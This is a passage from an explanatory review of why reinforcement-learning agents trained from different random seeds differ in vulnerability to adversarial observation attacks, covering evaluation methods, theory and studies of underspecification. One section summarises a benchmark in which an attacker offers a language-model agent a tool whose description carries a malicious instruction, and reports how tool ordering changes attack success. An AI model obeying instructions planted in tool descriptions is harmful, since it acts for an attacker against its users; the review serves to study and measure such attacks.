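Because results vary so much between runs, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each combination of task and method. They attacked each agent with random readings and three of the older attacks, ranked the agents by their lowest reward, and selected the median agent. They then tested only that agent against the trained attackers.

Reporting the median makes comparisons between methods more stable but hides the spread between seeds, as in the group's earlier DDPG results. If individual agents varied by 25 points, as in the invented example, the median of 21 agents would vary by only about 7 points from one set of 21 to the next.

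The procedure is also limited because it chooses the median agent under the older attacks. The reversal in Hopper shows that this agent may not be the median under the stronger attack. Checking this would have required 100 to 200 attackers for each of the 21 agents, or up to 4,200 for each combination of task and method.

### 2,328 attackers per agent

More recent work has used more attackers but not more seeds. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) proposes a new training method and tests it and five others with 2,328 attackers per agent. Of these, 432 use robust Sarsa, 600 use the trained attacker from 2021, and 1,296 use a variant called PA-AD. A PA-AD attacker learns which action would hurt the agent most, and a gradient step then finds a false reading that pushes the agent towards that action.

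The 1,296 PA-AD attackers come from 432 combinations of settings with three attack seeds each. In a separate check, Andam and colleagues ran all 432 combinations against six agents trained with different defences and selected the strongest 5% against each, about 22 combinations. They compared these sets using Jaccard similarity, the number of shared members divided by the number of distinct members across both sets. For example, two sets of 22 that share 4 combinations have a similarity of 4/40, or 0.1. The measured similarities were low, so settings tuned to break one defence are often poor choices against another.

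If the same is true to any extent of agents that differ only in seed, a researcher who tunes an attack on one agent and reuses it on the others will probably find that the first looks the most vulnerable, which would distort the measured spread between them. The effect may be smaller for identically trained agents, because they should be more alike than agents with different defences, but Andam and colleagues did not test this. The safe procedure is to tune the attack separately on each agent.

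### Averages over attacks and averages over the worst

A researcher with hundreds of results per agent has to decide how to summarise them. Andam and colleagues plot the returns of five agents under the 432 PA-AD attacks. Both the mean and the median rank agent 1 first, even though it fails badly under the strongest attacks and agent 5 has no catastrophic results. The main text doesn't specify whether the agents differ in seed or in training method, so the plot is good evidence about how to summarise attack results but not about differences between seeds.

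They recommend reporting the minimum together with the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure from finance. For a chosen fraction α, CVaR is the average result over the worst α of the attackers. Two invented agents facing 100 attackers show how it behaves:

| Summary of attacked success | Agent X: 10% under 5 attackers, 90% under 95 | Agent Y: 60% under all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 86% | 60% |
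| Worst 20% of attackers | 70% | 60% |
| Worst 10% of attackers | 50% | 60% |
| Worst 5% of attackers | 10% | 60% |

Which agent looks safer depends on the choice of α. Similarly, in Walker2d, the new method did better than the older SA penalty when α was 0.02 or less and worse when α was higher.

CVaR also depends on which attackers the researcher includes. Adding 100 useless attackers would double the number in the worst 10%, and agent X's score would rise from 50% to 70% without any change in the agent. A real attacker who can try many settings will also keep the best one instead of drawing one at random. I think the minimum, measured again on fresh episodes, is therefore the better main figure to report, with CVaR as a check on whether the minimum depends on a single outlier.

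The same summary can describe seeds. In the earlier example, the two worst of the five agents succeed 38% and 21% of the time, so the average over the worst 40% of agents is 29.5%. This number would matter to a laboratory that trains and tests only one agent.

### Could it all be test-set noise?

Keller Jordan argued in 2023 that differences in accuracy between image classifiers trained with different seeds are largely noise from the finite test set. If he is right, two such classifiers with different scores on one test set may be almost equally accurate on new images.

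A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose that test image i has a probability qᵢ, over training seeds, of getting the right label, and that a seed's success on one image is independent of its success on the others. The variance of accuracy between seeds on n images is then

(1/n²) · Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

Each model trained from a different seed correctly classifies some images that another gets wrong, but most of these differences cancel in the overall accuracy. The variance in accuracy shrinks as the test set grows, and with n test images the standard deviation is at most 50/√n percentage points.

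Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, take a different view of seeds in medical imaging. When someone compares one model from method A with one from method B, they add a separate seed term to the standard error:

SE² = SE²_test + δ²_A + δ²_B

Here SE_test comes from the limited number of test cases, and δ is the standard deviation between seeds. A larger test set reduces the first term but not the other two. With δ at 1 percentage point, their simulations indicate that a 1-point lead is likely to be a false claim at any test-set size, and that a lead must exceed about 3 points to be convincing.

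The two positions are closer than they look. The value of δ comes from studies with 16 to 188 test cases, and the coin flips in the simple model can produce a spread of this size on sets that small. If two seeds disagree on 5% of 91 cases, the standard deviation in accuracy is 1.7 points. Sanchez and colleagues expect the overall variability to be lower on larger test sets, though perhaps not within subgroups of patients.

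If episodes succeed or fail independently, the measured success rate under attack has a standard deviation of at most 5 points with 100 episodes and 1.6 points with 1,000. The sumo wrestlers' 22 points are far above both limits. Test-set noise also couldn't explain the 83-point gap that Le and Cao found between the certificates of image classifiers trained from different seeds.

A likely reason is that failures under attack are correlated. On ordinary images, each seed makes its own scattered mistakes. An attacker looks for a weakness and exploits it in every episode, so an agent with that weakness fails repeatedly and an agent without it doesn't. For example, Sumo victim 1 failed 880 times because of one bad habit, falling over while trying to tackle a kneeling opponent.

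Jordan's argument does apply to small differences, especially in clean success. An agent that succeeds in 95 of 100 undisturbed episodes may have a true success rate between about 89% and 98%. Two agents with the same measured clean success may therefore differ by several percentage points in their true success rates, so a study that matches agents on clean success needs many more than 100 episodes to make the match convincing.

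The seed term matters far more under attack than in medical imaging. If δ is 24.8 points, as in the invented example, and a researcher compares two recipes using one agent per recipe, the difference has a standard error of 35 points even with unlimited test episodes. Chance alone could produce a gap of 60 points. The researcher would need at least 13 agents per recipe to detect a true difference of 20 points.

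### When the test program has a seed

Tests of language-model agents have another source of variation, unrelated to the agent or the attack. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, found it in Agent Security Bench, a set of tests in which the attacker offers the agent an extra tool whose description contains a malicious instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent uses the tool.

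The benchmark program stores tool names in a Python "set", a collection without a fixed order. Each time the program starts, Python draws a random number called a hash seed, which determines the order in which the agent sees the tools. Some agents favour whichever tool comes first.

Bounite and Iklassov ran seven openly available models on 400 test cases. Repeated runs with the same hash seed on the same server gave identical outcomes. Changing only the hash seed changed up to 17% of an agent's outcomes, but the overall attack success rate moved by at most 5 percentage points because most of the changes cancelled out. The hash seed affected outcomes only through the order of the tools. In 5,439 comparisons where two seeds happened to produce the same order, no outcome differed.

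Fixing the order makes the results repeatable, but the order chosen still affects how often attacks succeed. The attacker's tools all have names that start with a capital letter, and computers usually sort capitals before lowercase letters. Switching from a reverse-sorted to a sorted list raised the number of successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, from 118 to 193 out of 400.

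None of these models differ in training seed, so the study can't measure how much training seeds matter. But someone who trained several copies of a model and ran each copy once, without fixing the hash seed, could find a gap of up to 5 points even if the copies had identical weights, and mistake it for an effect of the training seed. Identical runs through commercial interfaces also changed 13.8% of the outcomes for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon.

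Bounite and Iklassov handle tool order by shuffling the tools separately for each test case, using a recorded key, and averaging the results over several keys. After this, the hash seed no longer affected any outcome. The same method would suit a comparison of training seeds, testing every copy with the same set of keys and comparing their results key by key.

They also warn about agents that do nothing, because the benchmark counts an attack as failed if the agent never uses a tool. One defence wraps a warning around the task, and in 69% of the attacks it stopped on one agent, the agent never used a tool. A training seed that produced a passive agent would also look secure by this measure.

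### What a sound report contains

Papers in neighbouring fields often report too little to support this kind of analysis. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity and looked for 11 common methodological problems. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8. Only 27 defined their environment completely, so another team couldn't be sure of repeating the training in the other 39 with new seeds.

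A report on differences between training seeds should include:

- the full training recipe, the number of seeds, any runs that failed, and whether the agents share an earlier stage of training
- one row per agent, with clean and attacked success side by side and the number of episodes behind each
- every attack, its budget and the range of settings searched, with an equally thorough search for each agent
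- the result under each attack as well as the lowest, with the strongest attack measured again on fresh episodes
- repeated attacks on the same agent, and repeated tests with only the evaluation seed changed
- the spread between seeds after subtracting measurement noise, and the result of the worst agent
- a statement of what each plus-or-minus figure measures
- the share of episodes in which the agent did nothing or the program crashed

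The search for attacks takes the most computation. Andam and colleagues needed about 8,300 processor-hours per environment to evaluate six methods, or roughly 1,400 per method. To save time, they tried running robust Sarsa with up to 56 randomly chosen combinations of settings instead of all 432. The results improved with more samples, but no random search found a stronger attack than the full search did.

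Running quick attacks on every agent and the full search on only a few would take less compute than running the full search on all of them. Zhang and colleagues ran the full search on the median agent. Adding the agents that look most and least robust under the quick attacks would triple the compute for the search, but it would show whether the apparent gap between seeds remains when both agents face the stronger attack.

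## Why does equal success leave vulnerability undetermined?

An agent's return depends on what it does in the states it visits. In the earlier three-state example, two agents earned the same return although they responded differently to a reading that only an attacker would show them.

Training changes the weights to raise the return, so it does not directly shape responses that never affect the return. Those responses depend partly on the architecture and the task, which all seeds share, and partly on the random starting weights and chance events during training, which differ from seed to seed.

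### Two sensors that always agree

A small example shows how a learning algorithm can leave such responses unchanged. In each one-step episode, a hidden sign s is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Two sensors each report s, so the observation is x = s(1, 1). The agent picks +1 or −1 and earns a reward of 1 if its choice matches s.

The policy has two weights, w = (w₁, w₂), and takes the sign of w·x. During training it explores by choosing action a with probability

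π(a|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a · w·x))

Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, make rewarded actions more probable. In the simplest version, a reward r and a learning rate η give the update

Δw = η · r · ∇ log π(a|x) = η · r · a · (1 − π(a|x)) · x

The factors in front of x multiply to a single number, and x is either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), so every update adds the same amount to both weights. Training can change their sum, but w₁ − w₂ keeps its initial value.

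Suppose that three seeds give three different pairs of starting weights, and that training stops when the sum reaches 2:

| Starting weights | Final weights | w·x | Smallest change per input that flips the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1) | (1.1, 0.9) | 2s | 1 |
| (2, −2) | (3, −1) | 2s | 0.5 |
| (9, −9) | (10, −8) | 2s | 0.11 |

The action probabilities depend only on the sum of the weights, because w·x equals s(w₁ + w₂). That sum starts at zero for all three agents, so they all begin by guessing. If the three runs have the same signs and random draws, the agents take the same actions, earn the same rewards and make the same updates. Their learning curves are therefore identical, and testing the finished agents without disturbances could not distinguish them, however many episodes were run.

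An attacker who can change each input by up to ε, choosing the direction separately for each, can move w·x by up to ε(|w₁| + |w₂|). The action flips once this exceeds 2, so the last column is 2/(|w₁| + |w₂|). For example, if the attacker changes the true reading (1, 1) to (0.88, 1.12), the third agent computes 8.8 − 8.96 = −0.16 and picks the wrong action. The second gets 1.52 and the first 1.98, so both still pick the right one. The third agent in effect gives a large weight to the difference between the two sensors, which does no harm as long as they agree.

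If S is the sum of the weights and D is their difference, then |w₁| + |w₂| is the larger of |S| and |D|. The smallest harmful change is therefore |S|/|D|, capped at 1. No policy could do better than 1, because a change of that size can turn either observation into (0, 0), which contains no information about s. The vulnerability depends on both S, which the reward determines, and D, which the seed determines.

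Longer training would help the third agent, since the leftover difference matters less as S grows. But updates shrink as the agent grows more confident, so at a learning rate of 0.1, S would take more than 300 million episodes to reach 18, where this agent would be as robust as the first.

### Weight decay, noise and many inputs

Weight decay, a common addition to training, multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each update. Training for reward restores the sum but not the difference. With a factor of 0.999, a difference of 18 falls to 0.12 after 5,000 updates, and the third agent ends up as robust as the first.

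Sensor noise, however, makes the return depend on the difference. If each sensor had independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the final policies in the table would pick the right action 99.8%, 90% and 62% of the time. They would no longer earn equal returns, and policy-gradient training would push the difference towards zero.

The table uses deliberately extreme starting weights. A standard initialisation would draw each of the two weights with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The weights would then differ by more than 2 in only about one seed in twenty, and the agents trained from the other seeds would be as robust as possible.

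With many inputs, the seed has almost no influence on how large a change must be to flip the action. Take an image of 100 × 100 pixels that all carry the same sign, s, with random starting weights of a typical size, 0.01. After training to w·x = 2s, the absolute values of the 10,000 weights add up to about 80, so a change of 2/80 = 0.025 per pixel flips the action. Every seed produces an agent this fragile, because so many random numbers average out that the sum of absolute weights varies by less than 1% between seeds. The seed does determine which pattern of pixel changes flips the action.

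So leftover starting weights are a better explanation of why agents are vulnerable than of why one agent is much more vulnerable than another. They can produce a large gap in success under attack at one budget. For example, if one agent fails at ε = 0.09 and another at ε = 0.11, an attack with ε = 0.1 defeats only the first. At most other budgets, both would succeed or both would fail. This is a good reason to test seeds at several budgets before concluding that one is safer.

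The image example also shows why random noise is a weak test. Noise of size 0.025 on every pixel typically moves w·x by only 0.025, because the random changes mostly cancel. An attacker limited to the same size of change per pixel can make every change push w·x in the same direction, moving it by 2, or 80 times as far.

### How far this carries over to networks

Part of the derivation also holds for larger networks. If the first layer connects to every input and the network is trained with plain gradient descent, each update to a first-layer neuron's weights is a weighted sum of the inputs it received. If the inputs never vary in some direction, the first-layer weights in that direction keep their starting values, regardless of how many layers follow.

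Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, work out the consequences for a classifier with one hidden layer. Their training data fill only some of the d input dimensions and leave ℓ of them unused. Only the first layer learns. If k of the m hidden neurons are active for an input, the output's gradient in the unused directions has a length of at least

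√(kℓ / 2md)

With half the neurons active and half the dimensions unused, that is about 0.35. Suppose an input has 784 values of typical size 1, so its length is 28, and the network's output is 2. By a straight-line estimate, the nearest point with a different label is then within about 6 units, along a direction in which no real example varies. A large gradient alone doesn't prove that such a point exists, so Melamed and colleagues prove it separately for networks with many more unused dimensions than neurons. They also show that a single direction works for every input.

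The bound on the gradient fails with probability at most e^(−ℓ/16) over the starting weights. With 392 unused dimensions, it fails for fewer than one seed in ten billion. This agrees with the image example, where practically every seed has the weakness.

The same theory covers two remedies. Starting with smaller weights lowers the gradient in proportion, and weight decay shrinks the leftover part by a fixed factor per step, as with the two sensors. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller first-layer starting weights in a three-layer network by searching for harmful changes to 200 inputs. The attacker needed larger changes when it could move in any direction or only in directions that the data don't use. Smaller starting weights made almost no difference when the attacker had to stay within the directions that the data use, so the weaknesses there must have another cause.

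Deep reinforcement learning departs from this theory in several ways. The later layers also learn, and they can magnify or suppress whatever is left over in the first layer. Most agents train with the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's update separately, so the updates no longer have to be sums of inputs. Real observations also rarely leave a direction completely unused. In the handwritten digits that Melamed and colleagues examined, 86 of 784 directions hold 90% of the variation, but the others hold the rest, so training still acts on them weakly.

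### Which states does training reach?

An agent's own behaviour partly determines which inputs it trains on, and the environment determines the rest. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, analyse a case simple enough for proofs. The state is a list of D numbers that changes according to

x_h = A·x_(h−1) + B·u_(h−1), with u = K·x

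The matrices A and B describe the system, u is the action, and K is the controller that training adjusts. The cost is the squared size of the state, summed over H steps. Training uses only a few starting states, so infinitely many controllers reach the lowest possible training cost. These controllers can behave arbitrarily differently from other starting states.

Razin and colleagues prove that every policy-gradient update is a combination of the states visited in training. Their controllers start with all weights at zero (K = 0), so the trained controller still does not respond in any direction that training never visits. The same algebra implies that a controller with random starting weights would keep its initial random response in those directions, although their proofs don't cover that case.

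How much stays undetermined depends on the system. In one of their examples, the state never leaves the directions it started in, and the controller learns nothing about any others. In another, the uncontrolled system carries a single starting state through all D directions in turn. There, the excess cost from unseen starting directions is at most

4(D − 1)² / (H + D)²

of what it would be if the controller ignored those directions. With 5 dimensions and 20 steps, that is about 10%. The controller learns about the other directions because it is bad at first and lets the state wander through them. A system that corrected itself from the start would have taught it less.

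This analysis is the most direct theoretical support in reinforcement learning for the argument from unvisited states. It covers new starting positions but not false readings. It also assumes that the linear controller's weights start at zero, so it doesn't cover seeds that differ in their starting weights.

### Early luck feeds on itself

All agents in the two-sensor example see the same data, but real agents gather their own, so the kind of feedback suspected in the Breakout runs can occur.

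Suppose two routes lead to a goal equally well. In each episode, an agent picks a route with probability proportional to one plus the number of times it has already taken that route. The first choice is even, and the second favours the route already taken by two to one. Under this process, known as Pólya's urn, every split between the routes after 100 episodes, from 0–100 to 100–0, is equally likely. Every agent reaches the goal every time, but about one in ten will have taken the left route fewer than ten times, and about one in ten will have taken the right route fewer than ten times.

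Policy-gradient training uses different formulas but creates the same feedback, because it makes rewarded actions more common. Agents with equal returns can therefore have very different amounts of experience with parts of the environment. If an attacker makes an agent on its usual route see the other route, the agent receives observations it has hardly trained on. An agent that happened to use both routes during training would be better prepared, but its success rate without an attack would not show this.

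*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) offers indirect evidence that an agent's training experience affects its vulnerability. The attacker chooses the state in which an episode starts in a two-agent cooperative task. Agents trained with a varied pool of partners, built from four seeds at three skill levels each, had explored more states and were more robust. The paper suggests that the attacks work because agents behave unpredictably when they receive observations unlike those in training.

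The agents in that comparison differ in training method, so the result doesn't show that chance differences in experience between seeds have the same effect. That inference is plausible given how far the Breakout scores spread when only the starting weights differed, but those scores were measured without adversarial attacks.

### One mistake in fifty steps

One mistake can end an agent's whole episode, whereas a classifier's mistake affects only one answer. If a single wrong action is fatal and each of 50 steps has an independent error probability p, the agent succeeds with probability (1 − p)⁵⁰. The success rate is 61% when p is 1% and 8% when p is 5%.

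In the invented comparison at the start, agents A, B and C succeed 80%, 50% and 20% of the time under attack. By the same formula, those success rates correspond to error rates of 0.4%, 1.4% and 3.2% per step over 50 steps. A and C therefore differ by less than three percentage points in how often they err on a single false reading, but by 60 points in how often they succeed.

In many tasks, the agent can recover from a single mistake. If it fails only after two wrong actions in a row, error rates of 1% and 5% leave success rates of 99.5% and 89%, and most of the gap disappears. So one would expect larger differences between seeds in tasks where mistakes are hard to undo. For example, seeds should differ more in walking, where a robot that falls cannot continue, than in a maze, where it can turn back after a wrong turn.

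Errors under attack are also unlikely to be independent. A wrong action moves the agent into a state it wouldn't normally reach, where even true readings may be unfamiliar, so the next error becomes more likely. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) describes this as a known weakness of agents that learn by copying demonstrations, because the demonstrations contain few examples of recovery from mistakes. Agents trained by trial and error make mistakes during training and so get some practice in recovering, though how much they get is again partly a matter of chance.

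Errors compound as a matter of arithmetic, but how much this contributes to the measured differences between seeds is unknown. To find out, researchers would have to publish each agent's error rate per attacked step as well as its overall success, and none of the seed comparisons described so far reports both.

### Fifty image classifiers

Models with equal scores can have different weaknesses, and the best evidence for this comes from outside reinforcement learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) found such differences in image classifiers, language models and medical prediction systems. The set of models with near-equal test performance is called the Rashomon set. The term comes from the Rashomon effect, which the statistician Leo Breiman named in 2001 after the film in which witnesses give conflicting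 accounts of one event.

One of their examples, a standard epidemic model, resembles the two sensors. The model has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period T. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/T per day, so early data determine only this difference. A disease with β = 1.3 and T = 1 day grows at the same rate, 0.3 per day, as one with β = 0.35 and T = 20 days. But the standard equations give a peak of about 3% of the population infected at once in the first case and 58% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data, the forecast depended on the initial value of T they used for the fit.

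In their main experiments, they train the same model several times with small changes, usually only to the seed, and confirm that ordinary test scores are nearly equal. They then give every copy a stress test, which measures a practically important behaviour that the ordinary score doesn't.

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the random seed. Their stress tests included artificially damaged photos and ObjectNet, a separate collection of familiar objects in unusual settings.

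| Test | Mean accuracy of 50 models | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photos | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The spread on pixelated photos is 2.4 points, 24 times the spread on ordinary ones. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 photos, so random variation in the choice of photos could account for at most about 0.2 points of that spread. The spread on ordinary photos is no larger than one would expect if the models' mistakes were random.

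Ordinary accuracy also predicted stress-test performance poorly. For each type of damage, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between the two included zero. With 50 models the intervals are fairly wide, so a weak relationship remains possible, but picking the model with the best ordinary accuracy would have done little to avoid the fragile ones.

These models are tested on damaged photos rather than against an attacker, and the damage is the same for every model. The spread is also much smaller than the 22 points among the sumo wrestlers. The experiment shows convincingly that a seed can change robustness while accuracy stays the same, but it doesn't estimate how large the effect would be for an agent under attack.

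Larger models did not remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of a bigger image classifier from one pretrained network. Ordinary accuracy again varied by 0.1 points, while accuracy on photos with altered contrast varied by 1.9. (These copies differed in how the researchers drew the new starting weights as well as in the seed, so this isn't purely an effect of the seed.)

They pretrained BERT, an early language model, with five random seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times, which let them separate the effects of the two training stages. On a task that scores how similar two sentences are, all 100 models' scores had correlations with human ratings between 0.87 and 0.90. But their reliance on gender stereotypes about occupations, measured as a correlation with real employment figures, ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some of these differences came from the pretraining seed.

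### Weaknesses that every seed would share

Some failures are not caused by underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues describe what they call a structural failure, in which a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. The marks predicted cancer in the training data, so any model trained to predict well on those data would learn to use them and would fail in the same way, whatever its seed.

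Differences between seeds therefore help identify the cause. If some agents trained with one recipe resist an attack and others with the same clean success don't, the task did not require the weakness, and in principle someone could remove it without lowering the score. If every seed fails, the task may require the weakness, or the agents may all have it by chance, which the image example showed can happen.

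D'Amour and colleagues also prove a result close to an adversarial one, for networks whose first layer is random and fixed and whose second layer is trained. When the networks are very large, two with different random first layers have indistinguishable test errors. An attacker who knows one network's first layer can roughly triple that network's error by adding the same small shift to every input, while hardly affecting the other network. As with the 10,000 pixels, each network has its own weak direction, and neither is more robust. A test that applied one of these shifts to both networks would rank them very differently, even though attacks tuned to each would be equally effective.

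Averaging several models is a common response to this kind of variation. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, accepts that averaging often helps but doubts it solves the problem. When models differ a lot on a stress test, their average can do worse than the best single model. D'Amour prefers to state the missing requirement explicitly, for example by adding a stress test to the criteria for choosing a model.

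In later studies of image classifiers, seeds with above-average robustness tended to keep that advantage on new images, while seeds with above-average clean accuracy mostly lost theirs. Le and Cao cite Picard, who found a standard deviation of 0.1 points in ImageNet accuracy across 50 seeds, and Jordan, who found a correlation of 0.03 between seeds' accuracy on one test set and their accuracy on a second. For certified robustness, Le and Cao's own correlations between test sets were 0.96 on one dataset and 0.46 on another.

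### Taxi drivers with identical behaviour

Gross and colleagues extended the idea to agents that act over many steps, and they controlled for success more strictly than the other researchers discussed here. Their agent drives a taxi on a small grid, picking up and delivering passengers before the fuel runs out. They computed an ideal policy for completing five jobs and trained 100 neural networks to copy it, changing only the seed.

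Gross and colleagues used a model checker, a program that checks every state a policy can reach and computes exact probabilities, so their results didn't depend on which episodes were sampled. They found that 82 of the 100 networks visited the same states, took the same actions and always completed the five jobs. These networks still differed in how strongly each input influenced their decisions.

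The researchers took five of these 82 and asked them to complete more jobs:

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 88% | 18% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

At seven jobs, the success rates range from 0% to 100%. The number of completed jobs is one of the inputs, so a longer shift presumably produced values that were absent from the networks' training, and each network responded to them differently. Neither differences in skill nor a lucky test sample can explain the range, because the behaviour on five jobs was provably identical.

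A majority vote of the five networks completed seven jobs every time, while a network picked at random did so 42% of the time. At eight jobs the vote always failed, but network 2 alone still succeeded 23% of the time, which supports D'Amour's warning about averages.

The experiment supports the central argument better than any other, but the networks learned by copying, so they all trained on the same data and could not diverge through their own experience. The experiment also didn't test them against attacks. A longer shift is a natural change, and a network that handles it well may still fail on a small false reading. Ahmed did attack agents trained by reward. His three fine-tuned path-finders averaged between 94.6% and 95.1% success across all attacks, but between 72.5% and 84.2% in their worst setting.

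### Testing the causes in reinforcement learning

Each proposed cause has some support, but little of it comes from agents that learned by trial and error and then faced an attacker.

| Causal claim | Support from reinforcement learning | A direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Training leaves responses in unvisited directions unchanged | Razin and colleagues prove it for linear controllers | Start from random weights and attack the finished controllers |
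| Leftover starting weights create weaknesses | None in the studies above; the proof is for classifiers | Shrink the starting weights and see whether attacked success rises |
| Chance differences in experience make some seeds weaker | Indirect, from agents with more varied training | Train several seeds on the same recorded experience and compare the spread |
| Small errors per step add up to large gaps | Arithmetic only | Record errors per attacked step for every seed |
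| Agents that behave identically can respond differently to new inputs | Shown for copied taxi policies, without an attacker | Repeat the comparison with agents trained by reward, under attack |

One experiment could separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the agent's experience. Researchers would train an agent on each of the 25 combinations of five sets of starting weights and five exploration seeds, then attack them all. If agents with the same starting weights were similarly vulnerable, smaller starting weights or weight decay would be the obvious things to try. If vulnerability depended on the exploration seed instead, varying the training more would be a better choice. Vulnerability might also show no pattern by either one. That seems quite likely, given how quickly small differences can grow during training, and it would mean that researchers couldn't predict an agent's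 weaknesses from its seeds and would have to attack it to find them.

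## Do agents from different seeds share the same weaknesses?

If finding an agent's weaknesses requires attacking it, it matters whether an attack found on one agent also works on another. This is separate from how vulnerable each agent is. In the invented example below, each pair of agents faces the same four false readings.

| Invented pair | Readings that defeat the first agent | Readings that defeat the second agent | Equally vulnerable? | Shared weaknesses? |
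|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and E | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | Yes | Yes |
| F and G | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | Yes | No |
| H and J | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | No | Yes, in one direction |
| L and M | 1 | 2, 3, 4 | No | No |

The transfer rate from one agent to another is the share of attacks defeating the first that also defeat the second. The rate can depend on direction. It is 100% from agent H to agent J, but 25% from J to H. It also needs a baseline, because if half of all random disturbances defeat an agent, about half of any list of attacks will defeat it too.

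Failure rates alone can't show whether two agents share the same weaknesses. Agents A and C, from the invented comparison at the start, fail in 20 and 80 of 100 episodes under attack, but the number of episodes in which both fail could be anything from 0 to 20. The sumo wrestlers' losses can't show this either, because each victim faced its own adversary.

### Attacks computed on another seed

Huang and colleagues ran the earliest direct test, on four Atari games and three learning algorithms. For each of the 12 combinations, they trained five agents from different random starting weights and kept at most three, all scoring within 80% of the best one. They computed FGSM changes to the input using one agent, applied them to another agent's input, and tried every pairing.

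The transferred attacks worked, but less well than attacks computed on the target itself. Attacks from an agent trained with a different algorithm were even weaker, although they still lowered the score considerably in most games, especially at larger budgets.

Whether an attack transfers between agents also depends on how it changes the image. When attacks could change a few pixels by a large amount, instead of every pixel slightly, those designed against an agent trained with a different algorithm usually worked nearly as well as those designed against the target itself. One such attack on Pong drew a fake ball below the real one. This would presumably fool any agent that follows the ball, whatever its seed.

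Because it filters agents by score, this experiment is one of the few that control for clean success, but the control is loose, and one agent may still score 20% below another. For some combinations of game and algorithm, including one with Seaquest, only one agent remained after filtering, so there was no second seed to transfer an attack from. The results are plotted as curves for each game and algorithm, with each point averaged over ten episodes per target. They show that seeds share weaknesses, but not whether some seeds are more vulnerable than others, which the experiment wasn't designed to measure.

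### One pattern for every frame

Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, gives a reason to expect shared weaknesses. Korkmaz computed a harmful change for one random frame of an Atari game and added the same pattern to every frame of another episode. Korkmaz measured the damage as the lost score divided by the largest possible loss, which results from always picking the worst action. In six games the pattern caused between 52% and 100% of that loss, while random noise of the same size caused 3% to 8%.

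Korkmaz also computed patterns on ordinary agents and applied them to agents trained with the SA penalty, which is meant to make agents resist false readings:

| Game the protected agent plays | Random noise | Pattern from an ordinary agent, same game | Pattern from an ordinary agent, different game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 2% | 40% | 55% |
| Pong | 2% | 100% | 66% |
| BankHeist | 6% | 76% | 24% |

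Korkmaz concludes that the weakness comes from the games. On this view, the images contain patterns that help an agent choose good actions but that a tiny change can alter, and every agent learns to use them. Korkmaz compares games and training methods, not seeds. But an ordinary agent and a protected one come from separate training runs, presumably with different starting weights, so a weakness they share has probably also survived a change of seed.

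The result depends on the method used to find the pattern. With another standard method, the loss in the game JamesBond fell from 61% to 2%. Each figure is an average over only ten episodes.

### Scattered weak spots

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, seem to find the opposite in image classifiers. They trained several networks that differed only in their starting weights and had the same accuracy and overall resistance to attack. They ran the same attack on each network, using the same image, and plotted the harmful changes it found. The changes were widely scattered, so they concluded that each network has its own vulnerable spots.

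The two findings are compatible. An attack stops when it has found one harmful change, and a network may have many. Two networks with the same weak spots could produce scattered points because the search ends in a different spot each time. The plot also shows only two randomly chosen input values out of the hundreds or thousands in an image. Showing that the weaknesses differ would require applying each network's harmful change to the others and seeing it fail.

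In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) tested one network on inputs built for another. They adjusted an image of random noise until the first network represented it almost exactly as it represented a photo. They then measured how similarly a second network, trained from different starting weights, represented the two images.

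The two networks scored 0.97 out of 1 on a standard similarity measure for ordinary photos, but only about 0.6 for the constructed images. So networks from different seeds can look nearly identical on normal data and still disagree about unusual inputs. For two networks trained to resist attacks, the score on constructed images was about 0.93. Such networks may be harder to attack but also more alike, in which case an attack that breaks one would be more likely to break the other. This evidence is indirect, because Nanda and colleagues measured what the networks ignore rather than what they respond to, which is what an attack exploits.

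### A shared part and a private part

In the earlier example of an image with 10,000 pixels, agents from different seeds are equally vulnerable but don't share a weakness. An attack computed on one agent affects another no more than random noise would, because their starting weights are unrelated.

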